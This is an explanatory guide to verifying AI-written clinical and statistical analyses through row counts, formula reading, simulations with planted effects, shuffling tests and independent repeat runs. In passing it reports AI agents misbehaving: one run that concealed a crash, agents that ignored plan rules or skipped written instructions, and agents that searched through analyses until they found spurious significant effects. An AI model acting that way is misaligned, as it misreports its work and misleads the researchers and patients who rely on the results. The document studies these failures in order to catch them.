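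The log should record the exact script, the versions of the software and packages, any random seed, every warning and error, all printed output, and a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data file). It should also include failed attempts. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), which studied AI systems that carry out research from start to finish, argues that many flaws in method cannot be found from the finished paper alone and recommends keeping full logs and code for inspection.

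### Counting rows after every filter and merge

Each time a script filters or merges data, it can lose or duplicate patients. A reviewer can catch this by printing the number of rows, distinct patients, and events after every such line. Here is an invented log for the pancreatic cancer trial, which has 334 patients and 191 deaths.

| Step in the script | Rows | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
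| Load the randomisation list and add the death records | 334 | 334 | 191 |
| Add the baseline blood tests | 361 | 334 | 207 |
| Keep patients with more than zero days of follow-up | 355 | 328 | 207 |

The second step added 27 rows but no patients, because 27 people had two blood tests on file. Sixteen of them died, and the script now counts each of those deaths twice. The third step removed six patients whose last contact was on the day of randomisation, which violates the specification's requirement to include all randomised patients. The Cox model would run on these 355 rows and return an ordinary-looking hazard ratio with a confidence interval that is slightly too narrow.

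Yan and colleagues found examples of both faults. DS-STAR was supposed to place two top-five rankings side by side, but it paired every entry in one with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. In another task, an agent used an inner join, a merge that keeps only records found in both tables, and lost a year of data. The researchers built RADAR, which records row counts and other facts about each operation and flags any next step by the agent that conflicts with them. Over 1,054 tasks, RADAR produced 289 silent errors, compared with 377 when the researchers switched off these checks and the feedback and repairs that went with them.

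RADAR reduced some kinds of error much more than others. Faulty transformations of the data, which include bad merges, appeared in 3.7% of its delivered results, compared with 12.4% of DS-STAR's. Wrong choices of scope or data appeared in 15.6%, compared with 17.6% for DS-STAR. A program can detect a merge that turns two sets of five rows into 25, but to catch a wrong choice of scope, someone has to know which patients the question is about.

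The eye study had an error of that second kind. In all six Chat and Code runs where Claude wrote its own plan, and in one Cowork run, the analysis of the first outcome included 5,794 eyes, while the reference had 5,978. The code used a strict inequality ("more than" instead of "at least"), which excluded 184 eyes exactly on a boundary. The error barely affected the main results, so checking whether they looked reasonable would not have revealed it. Comparing independent repeat runs would not have revealed it either, because they made the same mistake.

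A row count would have shown 2,008 of the 7,802 eyes dropping out, which looks no more suspicious than the correct 1,824. The checker therefore also has to count the eyes that lie exactly on each cut-off. Here that count is 184, and the clinician has to decide whether those eyes belong in the analysis.

Too many rows can also make a model look better than it is. When a variable changes during follow-up, analysts often split each patient's follow-up into intervals, with one row per interval. One Cowork run that had received the finished plan switched from R to Python and cut the data into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the reference. This raised the concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs in which the model correctly predicts who has the event first, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues note that the model's output alone gave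 no sign of the problem, and a researcher might well have welcomed the higher figure.

Given the cohort sizes, that run had about 14 rows per eye instead of six. A checker without a reference could choose ten eyes, work out from the plan how many intervals each should have, and compare those counts with the script's. Total follow-up time and total events should also be the same before and after splitting. Comparing these totals catches lost or duplicated time but not extra cuts alone, so the hand count is still necessary.

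### Reading the formula against the specification

The model formula is usually one line of code. In R, the main analysis of the pancreatic cancer trial could be `coxph(Surv(months, died) ~ arm)`. The outcome is to the left of the tilde, and the explanatory variables are to the right. The checker lists the variables in the specification and those in the formula, then accounts for any that appear in only one list. The checker also confirms how the script treats each variable (as a number or as categories), which group is the comparison group, and whether any patients get extra weight.

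In the eye study, this would have been the most useful check. The finished plan excluded the number of injections from the Cox model and gave the reason, but Claude included it in all eight completed runs that received this plan. A patient's injection count grows during follow-up and can depend on how the eye is doing, so including it may absorb part of the effect of the eye's initial condition. In the reference analysis, each extra five letters of starting vision had a hazard ratio of 1.434, meaning a 43% higher rate of reaching 70 letters. Four of the eight runs gave hazard ratios between 1.22 and 1.26. The lowest means a 22% higher rate, about half the increase in the reference analysis.

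The other four runs gave values of about 1.43 or 1.44, which are almost exactly right, but they used a formula that the plan had ruled out. A comparison with the reference answer would have missed this. A reviewer can catch the error in all eight runs without a reference answer by reading each run's formula and seeing that it includes a variable the plan forbids.

*PARIS* (Cruz et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness in a system of AI agents that writes literature reviews. The agents could silently skip rules that existed only as written instructions. When it is important to exclude a variable, the script should therefore have a line of code that stops it if that variable appears in the formula, as well as a written instruction.

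Good plans did not always lead to good code. All nine plans that Claude wrote chose suitable statistical methods, but the two that Wu and colleagues judged best led to the worst results. One was from the run in which the code crashed and Claude concealed the crash. The other plan excluded the injection count, but its script included it and returned an HR of 1.329. The least specific plan led to the correct 5,978 eyes and an HR of 1.427. Nine plans are too few to conclude that planning makes no difference, and seven of the eight completed runs that were given a finished plan produced the right number of eyes.

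### Running the assumption checks

Claude rarely checked whether its statistical models suited the data unless someone asked. In the original runs it never tested for proportional hazards or for variables that overlap too much, and only one run mentioned proportional hazards. When the researchers later asked for these diagnostics, it did them in 17 of 18 runs. The easy solution is to write the checks into the specification, and three of them would have been relevant to the eye data.

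**Is the HR constant over time?** At each event, the analyst takes the covariate value of the patient who had the event and subtracts the average among everyone still at risk. If the HR is constant, these differences (adjusted versions are called Schoenfeld residuals) should show no trend over time. Suppose the new pancreatic cancer drug halves the death rate in the first year and does nothing in the second. A Cox model might then report an HR of about 0.7, which is wrong for both years.

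The variance inflation factor measures how much one variable overlaps with the others in a model. It equals 1 ÷ (1 − R²), where R² is the share of that variable's variation that the others can predict. If R² is 0.8, the factor is 5 and the confidence interval is about 2.2 times as wide as it would be without the overlap. In the eye data, the choice of drug partly overlapped with the period of treatment, which makes it harder to separate the effect of a drug from that of improving care.

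**Are the rows independent?** Two eyes in one person share an age, genes and a doctor, so they carry less information than two eyes from different people. The script should count patients as well as eyes and specify in the model which eyes belong to the same patient.

The published reference script failed the first and third of these checks.

Someone also has to act on the findings. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, describe a test of whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity. GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme values in the data, then fitted a straight line anyway and reported a strong association that those values had created. A test based on ranks, which extreme values affect much less, found no significant association. In the 222 hard tasks of their benchmark, GPT-5.4 made the right decision about significance 58.3% of the time. It did so with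 a p-value close to the reference only 30.5% of the time. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect.)

These analyses seldom fail because of arithmetic. Miao and colleagues also trained a small model for this work and examined the 213 tasks it failed. They found no case in which the right data and the right method had produced a wrong p-value. Recalculating a figure in other software will therefore miss most of these errors if the second program uses the same method. The analyst should state in the specification what they will do when a check fails, for instance that they will report a hazard ratio separately for each year if it changes over time.

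### Matching numbers, units and directions to the log

In the last step, the checker takes each number in the text, finds the line in the log that it came from, and confirms that the line refers to the same quantity, patients, model and unit. Searching the log for the digits isn't enough. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by AI research agents, mostly in the physical and computational sciences. They found 53 claims without proper support. In 47 of these, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else. A simple search for the value would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims.

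Some agents reported a standard deviation as if it were a mean, or the result of a single run as an average over several. One paper gave a multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the duration of a program step in seconds. The clinical equivalent would be reporting 0.70 as the age-adjusted HR when the 0.70 in the log is from the unadjusted model.

A number that an automatic checker cannot trace may still be genuine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but people could trace more than half of the claims it left uncertified. When the checker cannot trace a number, the next step is to ask which line of code produced it. Tracing is easier if code inserts the numbers into the text. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) describes an early system that links each result to the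 code behind it. Cruz et al. found that numbers written by the agents themselves were the least reliable part of their system's output. In one run, different agents counted the same category of studies as 13 and as 19 because they used different definitions.

Units can create a false alarm. Five of the runs in which Claude wrote its own plan reported an HR of 1.075 for starting vision, which seems far from the reference value of 1.434. But those runs measured the effect per letter, and the reference measured it per five letters. Hazard ratios multiply, so the conversion is:

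1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 = 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44

The two figures agree to within rounding. (Multiplying the 7.5% increase by five would give 1.375, which is wrong.) One fault remains, because a reader used to five-letter steps could mistake 1.075 for a negligible effect. Writing the unit beside every HR in both the specification and the text prevents this, and a reviewer can see that a unit is missing without a reference answer.

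Directions need the same care. In the eye study, an HR above 1 is good if the event is reaching 70 letters and bad if the event is losing that level of vision. The Cowork run with too many intervals reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. Its summary described this as paradoxical and gave a confident explanation. The number matched the log, so tracing alone would not have caught the problem. Two precautions would have exposed it without a reference: asking a clinician to write down the expected direction beforehand, and comparing the raw durations for eyes with better and worse starting vision. A surprising result can be true, but the checker should recheck the row counts and the formula before anyone tries to explain it.

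Another Cowork run reported that one drug, aflibercept, was significantly better at getting eyes to 70 letters, whereas the reference analysis found no such difference. The checker should look up the drug's HR and its confidence interval in the log. If the interval includes 1, the difference is not significant and the claim is wrong. If it excludes 1, the text matches the output, and the checker should then examine whether the formula is right and whether the patients on each drug were comparable at baseline.

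In most runs, Claude copied numbers from the log accurately, but it also copied the log's errors, including a wrongly defined group of eyes in one Chat run. Wu and colleagues rated eight of the 17 written summaries satisfactory on every criterion and found clinically meaningful errors in two.

### How far these findings apply

The eye study used one dataset and one AI agent, and the data had already been cleaned by hand. Hospital records with missing dates and duplicate entries would give a model more chances to go wrong. The exact error rates mean little because each combination of mode and task was run only three times. The model could also recall some of the published results when asked, but it evidently wasn't copying the answer, because it still reported 5,794 eyes after recalling the correct 5,978.

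A larger study had more favourable results. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol redo 20 published studies of a US cancer registry. The agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims. A numerical result counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the original. Of the 420 claims the agent could not reproduce, 251 failed because of problems with the data, such as records that were no longer available. The researchers attributed 48 failures to the agent, about 2% of all claims. Most of these were departures from the published method or comparison (25) or wrong selections of patients (13), the same kinds of fault as in the eye study.

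The agent also had the published papers, which contained the results it was trying to reproduce, so a wrong number of patients could show up as a mismatch in time to correct it. Nobody analyzing a new trial has published results to compare against. Without them, the agent's error rate would probably have been higher.

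## Testing the code on data with a known answer

A checker without an answer key can simulate a trial with a chosen drug effect and run the script on the simulated data. A script that cannot recover that effect should not be trusted with the real data. The checker can also alter the real data in ways that make the correct result certain. These known-answer tests can expose errors that reading the code would miss.

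### Planting an effect

The test starts with a generator, a short program that produces artificial patients. For the pancreatic cancer trial, it has four steps:

1. Set the death rates to 0.0578 per month on standard therapy and 0.0385 on the new drug, which plants a hazard ratio of 0.667.
2. For each patient, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and calculate the survival time as −ln(random number) ÷ death rate. A draw of 0.5 gives 12 months on standard therapy and 18 months on the new drug.
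3. End follow-up at two years, make some patients drop out, and save the records in the same format as the real files.
4. Run the model's script on these files without changing it, and compare its HR with 0.667.

One simulated trial of the planned size is a weak test of the code. With 191 deaths, 95% of estimates would fall between about 0.50 and 0.89 by chance, so correct code could easily return 0.85. A single simulated trial of 100,000 patients is more useful for finding bugs, because its estimate should fall between about 0.65 and 0.68. A result well outside that range suggests a mistake. To test the confidence intervals, the checker needs many simulated trials of the planned size. The proportion of intervals that contain the true value, 0.667, is called coverage and should be about 95%.

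The planted HR should not be 1, because it would stay 1 even if the code swapped the arms. The generator should also put some patients exactly on every cut-off. In the eye study, Claude's code lost the 184 eyes that lay on a cut-off. A generator that drew values from a continuous distribution would almost never have produced such an eye, so the faulty code would have passed the test.

### Shuffling the effect away

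In a second test, the checker keeps the real data but shuffles the arm labels among the patients, which removes any link between treatment and survival. In a simple comparison of two arms, the checker can shuffle the outcomes instead, as long as each survival time stays with the record of whether that patient died. Over thousands of shuffles, the script's p-value should be below 0.05 about 5% of the time, and the logarithm of the HR should average close to zero.

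A false positive rate above 5% often means that the script underestimates the uncertainty in its results. If a bad merge duplicated every patient, for example, about 17% of the shuffles would look significant. The checker will only see this by shuffling patients in the original files, before the merge. Shuffling the merged rows would often give a patient's two copies different labels, which would bring the rate back to 5% without fixing the merge.

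A script that always printed an HR of 1 would also pass, so shuffling works best alongside a planted effect.

### Real patients with simulated outcomes

Shuffling the labels also breaks any link between treatment and patient characteristics. That does no harm in a randomised trial. In a study of hospital records, however, doctors may have given the new drug mostly to younger patients, so the script has to adjust for age. To test the adjustment, the checker keeps each patient's real age, disease stage and treatment, and simulates only the survival times.

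Suppose 70% of patients on the new drug are under 65, compared with 50% on standard therapy. The generator makes older patients die at twice the rate of younger ones and gives the drug no effect. If younger patients have a death rate of 1, the average rates at the start of follow-up are:

- new drug: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3
- standard therapy: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

A script that ignored age would report an HR of about 0.87 (1.3 ÷ 1.5) for a drug with no effect, while one that adjusted for age correctly would average about 1. Using real patient characteristics also brings in correlations and odd values that nobody would think to invent. But the test covers only what the file contains. If doctors chose treatments partly by how frail a patient looked, and nobody recorded that, the script could pass the test and its estimate from the real data would still be biased.

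### Testing the analyst as well as the script

A finished script can pass all these tests and still give a misleading result if the model tried many analyses and kept the one that looked best. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested the whole process on simulated data from an employment programme with 2,000 participants and 18 outcome measurements, none of which the programme affected. They asked an agent based on GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding", and it reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets. Stronger models reported one less often, but Claude Opus 5.5 still did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%.

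The agent did no better with real data. The researchers made 102 datasets from three published economics studies by either shuffling the treatment labels or adding a column for an imaginary treatment. The agent reported a significant effect in 97% of them.

In another experiment, they planted a real effect by raising employment at 12 months by 6.2 percentage points. The agent found a significant result every time, but in 12 of 99 datasets it chose an outcome that the programme did not affect. Anyone who plants an effect therefore has to check which effect the model reports. When the researchers reran the agent's code from this experiment on new data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. The code worked properly, and the false findings came from how the agent chose among possible analyses.

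The request encouraged the agent to explore, so these rates don't apply to a trial with a fixed specification. They show what can happen when the specification doesn't fix the outcome or the patient group. In that case, the model should repeat the whole task on shuffled data, starting from a fresh copy of the files. The documentation must also match the altered data, because agents in early runs noticed discrepancies and spent time trying to resolve them.

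### Changes with a certain consequence

A checker can also change the real data in a way that must have a particular effect on the result, then run the script again. This requires no generator or repeated simulation. Software testers call it metamorphic testing, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of its use with language models, traces it to a 1998 paper.

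| Change to the data | What must happen | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the rows | Nothing changes | The script matches files by row position |
| Swap the two arm labels | The log HR changes sign, from −0.357 to 0.357 (an HR of 0.70 becomes 1.43) | A filter or correction applies to only one arm |
| Duplicate every patient under a new identifier | The HR barely moves, and its standard error shrinks by about √2 | The script discards records or uses a fixed number of patients |
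| Duplicate every eye under the same patient identifier | The standard error stays about the same | The script treats two eyes in one person as independent |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one trial to the next. It shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so doubling the number of patients divides it by about 1.41. For the pancreatic cancer trial, the standard error of the log HR would fall from 0.145 to 0.102, and the confidence interval would narrow from 0.53–0.93 to about 0.57–0.86. The code's results may not match these figures exactly, because copied patients die at the same times as the originals and R's Cox function uses an approximation for such ties.

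The last test in the table would have exposed the fault in the published eye analysis. Copying an eye's data adds no information about new patients, so it should not make the estimates more precise if the script accounts for which eyes belong to the same patient.

These tests take little effort, but they check only whether results are consistent with each other. Swapping the labels reverses the effect even if the labels were wrong to begin with, so the code in the retracted lung disease trial would probably have passed.

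### A sample size that is too small

Simulation is particularly good at exposing errors in a trial's size. Suppose a model plans a trial to detect an HR of 0.7 with equal arms, a two-sided significance level of 5% and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the drug works as expected. Schoenfeld's formula gives:

events = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 × (ln 0.7)²) ≈ 247

The model then writes that the trial needs 247 patients. But the formula counts events, and the draft E20 guideline on adaptive trials, which the FDA released for comment in 2025, also notes that power in such trials depends on events rather than participants. If only 60% of patients have an event during the trial, 247 patients provide about 148 events. The power is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below:

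√(148 × 0.5 × 0.5) × 0.357 − 1.96 ≈ 0.21

That probability is about 58%. The trial actually needs 247 ÷ 0.6, or about 412 patients.

A checker can find this mistake without knowing the formula by simulating 2,000 trials with 247 patients each, an HR of 0.7 and events in 60% of patients, then counting the significant results. About 1,170 trials would be significant instead of the 1,600 expected at 80% power. The same test would have shown that GPT-4o's 48-death plan had about 29% power.

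### How many repetitions are enough

A simulated percentage has some random error of its own, called Monte Carlo error, because the checker can run only a limited number of simulations. For a true percentage p and R simulated trials, its standard error is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ R)

For a power of 58% and 2,000 simulated trials, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. The simulated power will usually fall within two standard errors of the true power, a range of about 56% to 60%. That is far below 80%, so even 200 simulated trials would have been enough to reject the plan.

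Estimating coverage and false positive rates takes more repetitions than estimating power, because smaller differences matter. A regulator may not accept a false positive rate of 6% instead of 5%, while a power of 79% instead of 80% rarely matters.

| Simulated trials | Standard error of a 5% false positive rate, or of 95% coverage | Standard error of 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |
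| 2,000 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 100,000 | 0.07 points | 0.13 points |

In an example from comparisons of AI models, *Measured or Real?* (2026) shuffled the model labels 200 times on each of four benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, 5.0% to 7.0% of the shuffles produced a false finding, with a standard error of 1.5 to 1.8 points. These rates are consistent with the intended 5%, but 200 shuffles could not rule out a true rate of 7%.

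The checker decides on the smallest difference that would matter, then runs enough repetitions for that difference to equal about four standard errors. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 5% from one of 6% requires a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, and therefore 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0025² = 7,600 repetitions. The calculation is the same for 95% coverage. The draft E20 guideline suggests that 100,000 or more repetitions per scenario may be important for the false positive rate, and that fewer may be enough for power. If one Bayesian analysis takes a minute, 100,000 would take about 69 days on a single processor, so the work has to be split across many processors.

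### Tests of model-written trial designs

Simulation matters most for adaptive trials, in which investigators may stop early or change the design after looking at the data so far. Granholm (2025) explains in *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* that simple sample-size formulas cannot evaluate advanced designs of this kind. An error in the simulation code can therefore lead to a flaw in the trial's design.

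Padmanabhan and Baker (2025), in *BACTA-GPT*, trained a version of GPT-3.5, now long out of date, to write code for Bayesian adaptive trials. They used 32 handmade examples, then tested the model on four new trials with no reference answers. Experts read the output, ran the code, examined the posteriors and judged the code accurate. But the paper reports no power or false positive rates.

One published example uses a simulated trial of children's growth rates, with 200 patients in each arm, a standard deviation of 20 units and a planted treatment effect of 6. The code counts the trial as a success if the posterior probability that the effect exceeds 5 is above 95%. The standard error of the effect is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 2 units, so the estimate has to exceed about 5 + 1.645 × 2, or 8.3. If the true effect is 6, only about one trial in eight will succeed. The numbers were illustrative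 and a statistician supplied most of them, but simulating a few hundred trials would have revealed the low success rate.

The code also handles age incorrectly. BACTA-GPT's first version of the statistical model multiplied the age term by a coefficient, but the later version left it out. The generator also used each child's age minus the average age, while the analysis used the age itself. The coefficient could have absorbed that difference. Without it, the analysis cannot recover the planted age parameter of 1.10, and with almost no random noise its estimate would settle near 1.06. The treatment effect would still come out at about 6, because age is unrelated to treatment in the simulated data. A planted-effect test therefore has to check every parameter in the specification.

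A third fault is that the code generates 400 new patients after the interim analysis and ignores the first 200, whereas the statistician asked for 200 more. Counting the distinct patients would catch this.

Recent studies that test model-written trial simulations against known answers seem to be rare, but a physics paper offers a useful comparison. *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model* (2026) compared 50 model-written simulations with a reference. Only four ended in unresolved errors, but only 21 produced matching results. A simulation therefore needs to be checked before it is used to test other code.

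One way to test the code is to run it on a design whose properties are already known. With no adaptations, a simulator of the pancreatic cancer trial should return about 80% power at 191 deaths and an HR of 0.667. The exact answer is available for some designs. *StatClaim* (2026) recalculated 102 published designs for small cancer trials that stop early if too few patients respond, and used the proof checker Lean to verify their error and power bounds. One of these designs has a power of 90.284%, so a simulator that gave 85% for it after 10,000 repetitions would contain a mistake.

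Established software goes through similar tests. *adabay* (2026), an R package for Bayesian trials, is tested against exact calculations and other packages. Each new version must also reproduce stored results from fixed random seeds. This last test can detect whether an update altered the results, but not whether the original results were right.

### What regulators ask for

The E20 draft calls for sponsors to compare an adaptive design with a well-understood benchmark, such as a non-adaptive design. According to *Ready for the Clinic?* (2026), only five of 16 software packages for one type of adaptive trial explicitly include a non-adaptive design, although users can imitate one with ten of the other 11.

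Under the FDA draft, sponsors should also submit a report that justifies the scenarios, the method of generating data and the number of repetitions. Those who use custom software should include commented code, instructions for running it and the starting seed. This is a reasonable minimum for model-written code in any study because it lets another person repeat the test.

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) asks for simulation code and enough detail for the agency to verify the reported properties. For designs that must limit false positives, sponsors should simulate trials in which the drug has no effect and trials in which it works. If a Bayesian analysis relies on a sampler, they should also show that the sampler is reliable for that model. Simulation-based calibration is designed to check this.

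### Wrong assumptions and shared mistakes

A simulation tests the code only under the assumptions its author built in. If the simulated hazard ratio is constant, a Cox model will recover it, even if the real drug's effect changes over time. The checker should also simulate data that break the assumptions, such as a fading effect or a higher dropout rate among sicker patients, and measure how wrong the answer becomes. The E20 draft says that simulations cannot cover every situation in which a drug has no benefit.

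Code can also implement an unsuitable design correctly, and a simulation of that design can still estimate its properties accurately. *TrialDesignBench* (2026) asked language models to recommend statistical designs for 617 early-phase cancer trials and scored them against rules based on current methods. No model matched the rules. The models had particular trouble with facts that the trial records did not state, such as how fast patients would join compared with how long side effects take to appear.

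An analysis and its test are most likely to share a mistake when the same model writes both. A model that confuses events with patients may plan for 247 patients when the trial needs 247 events, then write a simulator in which every patient has an event. The simulation will show 80% power and appear to confirm the plan. A model may also wrongly treat the code "1" as the new drug in both the data generator and the analysis. The test will then recover the planted hazard ratio, but the analysis will reverse the treatment effect in the real data.

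Someone who has not seen the model's script should write the expected results from the specification and the data dictionary. A model can write the code that generates the artificial patients if a person checks a few of them by hand and the model writing the analysis cannot edit the test. The checker should also break a copy of the script on purpose, for example by swapping the treatment arms or duplicating the records, and confirm that the test fails.

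## Repeating the analysis and interpreting disagreement

When a drug company analyses an important trial, two programmers often produce the main results separately. The industry's name for this is independent double programming. Two people who cannot see each other's code will rarely make the same slip, so a slip by either one shows up as a difference. The usual steps are:

1. Both programmers receive the same specification and the same data files, which nobody may change.
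2. Each writes the analysis without seeing the other's code or results.
3. They compare the number of patients, the number of deaths and the total follow-up time, and only then the hazard ratio.
4. They trace every difference to the line of code that caused it.
5. They correct the code, or ask the authors of the specification to clarify it, and compare again.

Suppose one programmer gets an HR of 0.70 for the pancreatic cancer trial and the other gets 0.73. That gap could have dozens of causes. Comparing the counts narrows them down. Both programs include 334 patients, but the first has 191 deaths and the second has 187. The four missing deaths are all in the standard arm, and all occurred after the patient's last clinic visit, when the second program ends follow-up. The specification requires follow-up until death, so the second program is wrong to leave them out.

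Language models make this kind of repetition cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, one analysis by an AI agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so ten attempts at a task of that size would cost about $17. But agreement between two runs of one model is weaker evidence of a correct result than agreement between two programmers, because the runs share the same training and tendencies.

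### Repeat runs, a second model and a second language

Each repeat run has to be independent of earlier ones. Dobler and colleagues held ten separate chats for each task, cleared ChatGPT's memory before each one, gave the same instructions every time and generally allowed no further advice on methods. If an agent can read files, each run also needs its own folder, because otherwise the agent may find an earlier script and copy it.

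Repeating the analysis with a second model can reveal consistent errors that more runs of the first model would only repeat. Dobler and colleagues asked for a simulation that tested an "exact" confidence interval, which guarantees at least the stated coverage. None of the ten GPT-4o sessions chose an exact interval, but all three sessions did with o3, a newer OpenAI model that they also allowed to search the web.

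Repeating an analysis in another language, such as R instead of Python, mostly tests the software. The numerical problems in ChatGPT's analysis of two diagnostic tests appeared in its R scripts but not in the Python calculations during the chats. Some differences are harmless. R and SAS use different default approximations when several patients die at the same recorded time, so two correct programs can give slightly different hazard ratios. The checker should use the same approximation in both and decide, before comparing the results, how large a difference to accept. The second program must also be written from the specification, because a translation of the first script would copy its mistakes.

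### Rebuilding the analysis from its description

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AIRepr*, automated a version of double programming in which the second programmer sees only a description of the first one's work:

1. One model, the analyst, writes a description of its analysis steps, the code and a conclusion.
2. Another model, the inspector, receives the description and the location of the data files, but not the code.
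3. The inspector writes its own code from the description and runs it.
4. If the two results match, a person reviews the method. If they don't, the analyst revises its work.

Repeating an analysis from its written description tests whether the description contains everything the code does. In one run of the eye study, Claude's plan excluded the number of injections, but its script included it. An inspector that followed the plan would have left the variable out, and its hazard ratio would probably have differed from Claude's.

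Zeng and colleagues tested 15 pairs of analyst and inspector on 1,032 tasks with known answers. On average, the analyst was right in 64.4% of the analyses that the inspector could reproduce and 53.5% of those it could not. Reproducing an analysis is therefore evidence that the analyst is right, but more than a third of the reproduced analyses were still wrong.

In half of the failures, the description left out something the code did. In a third, it described a step differently from the code, and in the remaining 17% it included steps or assumptions that were not in the code. A trial report with that last fault might describe a check for duplicate patients that never took place.

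Models can also get better at reproducing each other's work without getting the answers right. On the hardest of the three benchmarks, the inspector reproduced 71.6% of the analyses by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, once o3-mini could revise its failures, compared with 66.5% for two human analysts. But the humans also got 66.5% of the answers right, while no model exceeded 36%. These models are now old, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current ones. Zeng and colleagues warn that an analyst and an inspector can be wrong in the same way. They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as inspector, rated its own analyses more favourably than other inspectors did, which is a good reason to use a different model for each role.

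### What a disagreement proves

Valentin and colleagues worked out how much one can learn from disagreement between programs when nobody has the correct program. They assume every input has exactly one correct output. The error rate, e, is the chance that a program the model writes gives the wrong output for a randomly chosen input. The disagreement rate, d, is the chance that two independently written programs give different outputs for the same input.

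Two correct programs would agree, so whenever two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong cannot be greater than the two separate chances added together:

d ≤ e + e = 2e, and therefore e ≥ d ÷ 2

If two scripts for the same task disagree on 30% of test files, the model's error rate on that task is at least 15%. The checker can calculate this without knowing which script is right.

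Two statistical scripts can agree on the real trial data but disagree on an artificial file with missing dates or patients whose values fall exactly on a cut-off, so it makes sense to compare them on many data files.

Valentin and colleagues tested the method with 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, 590 in total. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers compared them on 1,000 generated inputs. The method flagged 69% of the tasks with errors in one set and 66% in the other, and it flagged no task without errors, as the inequality guarantees. The researchers also ranked the models by how often each model's programs disagreed with each other and by how often they were wrong. The two rankings had correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order.

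Writing more programs helped more than testing on more inputs. For GPT-4o on the larger set of tasks, two programs revealed 40% of the faulty tasks and 50 programs revealed 81%. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the share revealed only from 68% to 74%. The tasks were much shorter than a trial analysis, so these rates may not apply to trial analyses.

### How many comparisons without a disagreement are enough

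If the disagreement rate were 5% or more, the chance of seeing no disagreement in one comparison would be at most 0.95. For 59 independent comparisons it would be at most:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

If the true disagreement rate were 5%, the probability of finding no disagreements in 59 comparisons would be just under 5%. After 59 comparisons without a disagreement, the checker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at or below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is at or below 1% takes 299 comparisons without a disagreement.

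Each comparison needs two new programs and a new input, so 59 comparisons require 118 runs. Twelve runs form 66 pairs, but these are not independent because each run appears in 11 of them.

The result also puts an upper limit on only the disagreement rate. The inequality gives a minimum error rate but no maximum, so a model that makes the same mistake every time could pass all 59 comparisons.

### When more than one answer is defensible

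The inequality also fails when a task has several acceptable answers. Dobler and colleagues gave o4-mini, another OpenAI model, data from studies of ductal carcinoma in situ, a non-invasive form of breast cancer. They asked it to choose its own methods and combine the studies' rates of invasive recurrence in the same breast. They describe its ten results as all different, although two pairs match when rounded to two decimals. The overall recurrence rate ranged from 0% to 15%, compared with 8% in their own analysis.

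Of the 45 pairs of runs, 43 disagree even after rounding. The inequality would put the error rate at 48% or more, but this task has no single correct model. Many runs would differ from any result a checker picked as the reference, and some of those runs would still be reasonable analyses.

Others were plainly wrong. One run seems to have confused two treatments. It gave recurrence rates of 21% after surgery without radiation and 16% after biopsy alone, while the other nine gave 11% and about 25%. Two runs reported an overall rate of 0% although their figures for individual treatments went up to 25%. One run's confidence interval included negative rates, which are impossible. The runs also differed in how they handled studies with no recurrences, which is partly a matter of judgement.

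All ten runs chose between two types of statistical model by applying a cut-off to a measure of how much the studies differed, a rule usually discouraged in the literature. Comparing the runs would not have revealed this weakness because they all shared it.

### Where the runs part ways

Bertran and colleagues repeated analyses on a much larger scale. Four models completed 4,946 runs on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI help slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views. A separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, and scored the run on 13 aspects of method. The auditor passed 67% of the runs.

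Results still varied after the audit. Runs differed in how many variables they adjusted for, which regression they used, how they calculated standard errors and whether they combined survey years. Results also depended on the agent's instructions, which ranged from doubting the hypothesis to finding the strongest possible evidence for it. Between these extremes, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the question. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive instructions, compared with 23% of those with neutral ones, but this narrowed the gap without closing it. Anyone who repeats an analysis should therefore use neutral wording and keep a record of the exact instructions.

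The auditor also did not consistently catch a simpler error. In fewer than 1% of runs, the agent reversed the direction of its conclusion. The researchers fixed this with a few lines of code that compared the sign of each estimate with the hypothesis.

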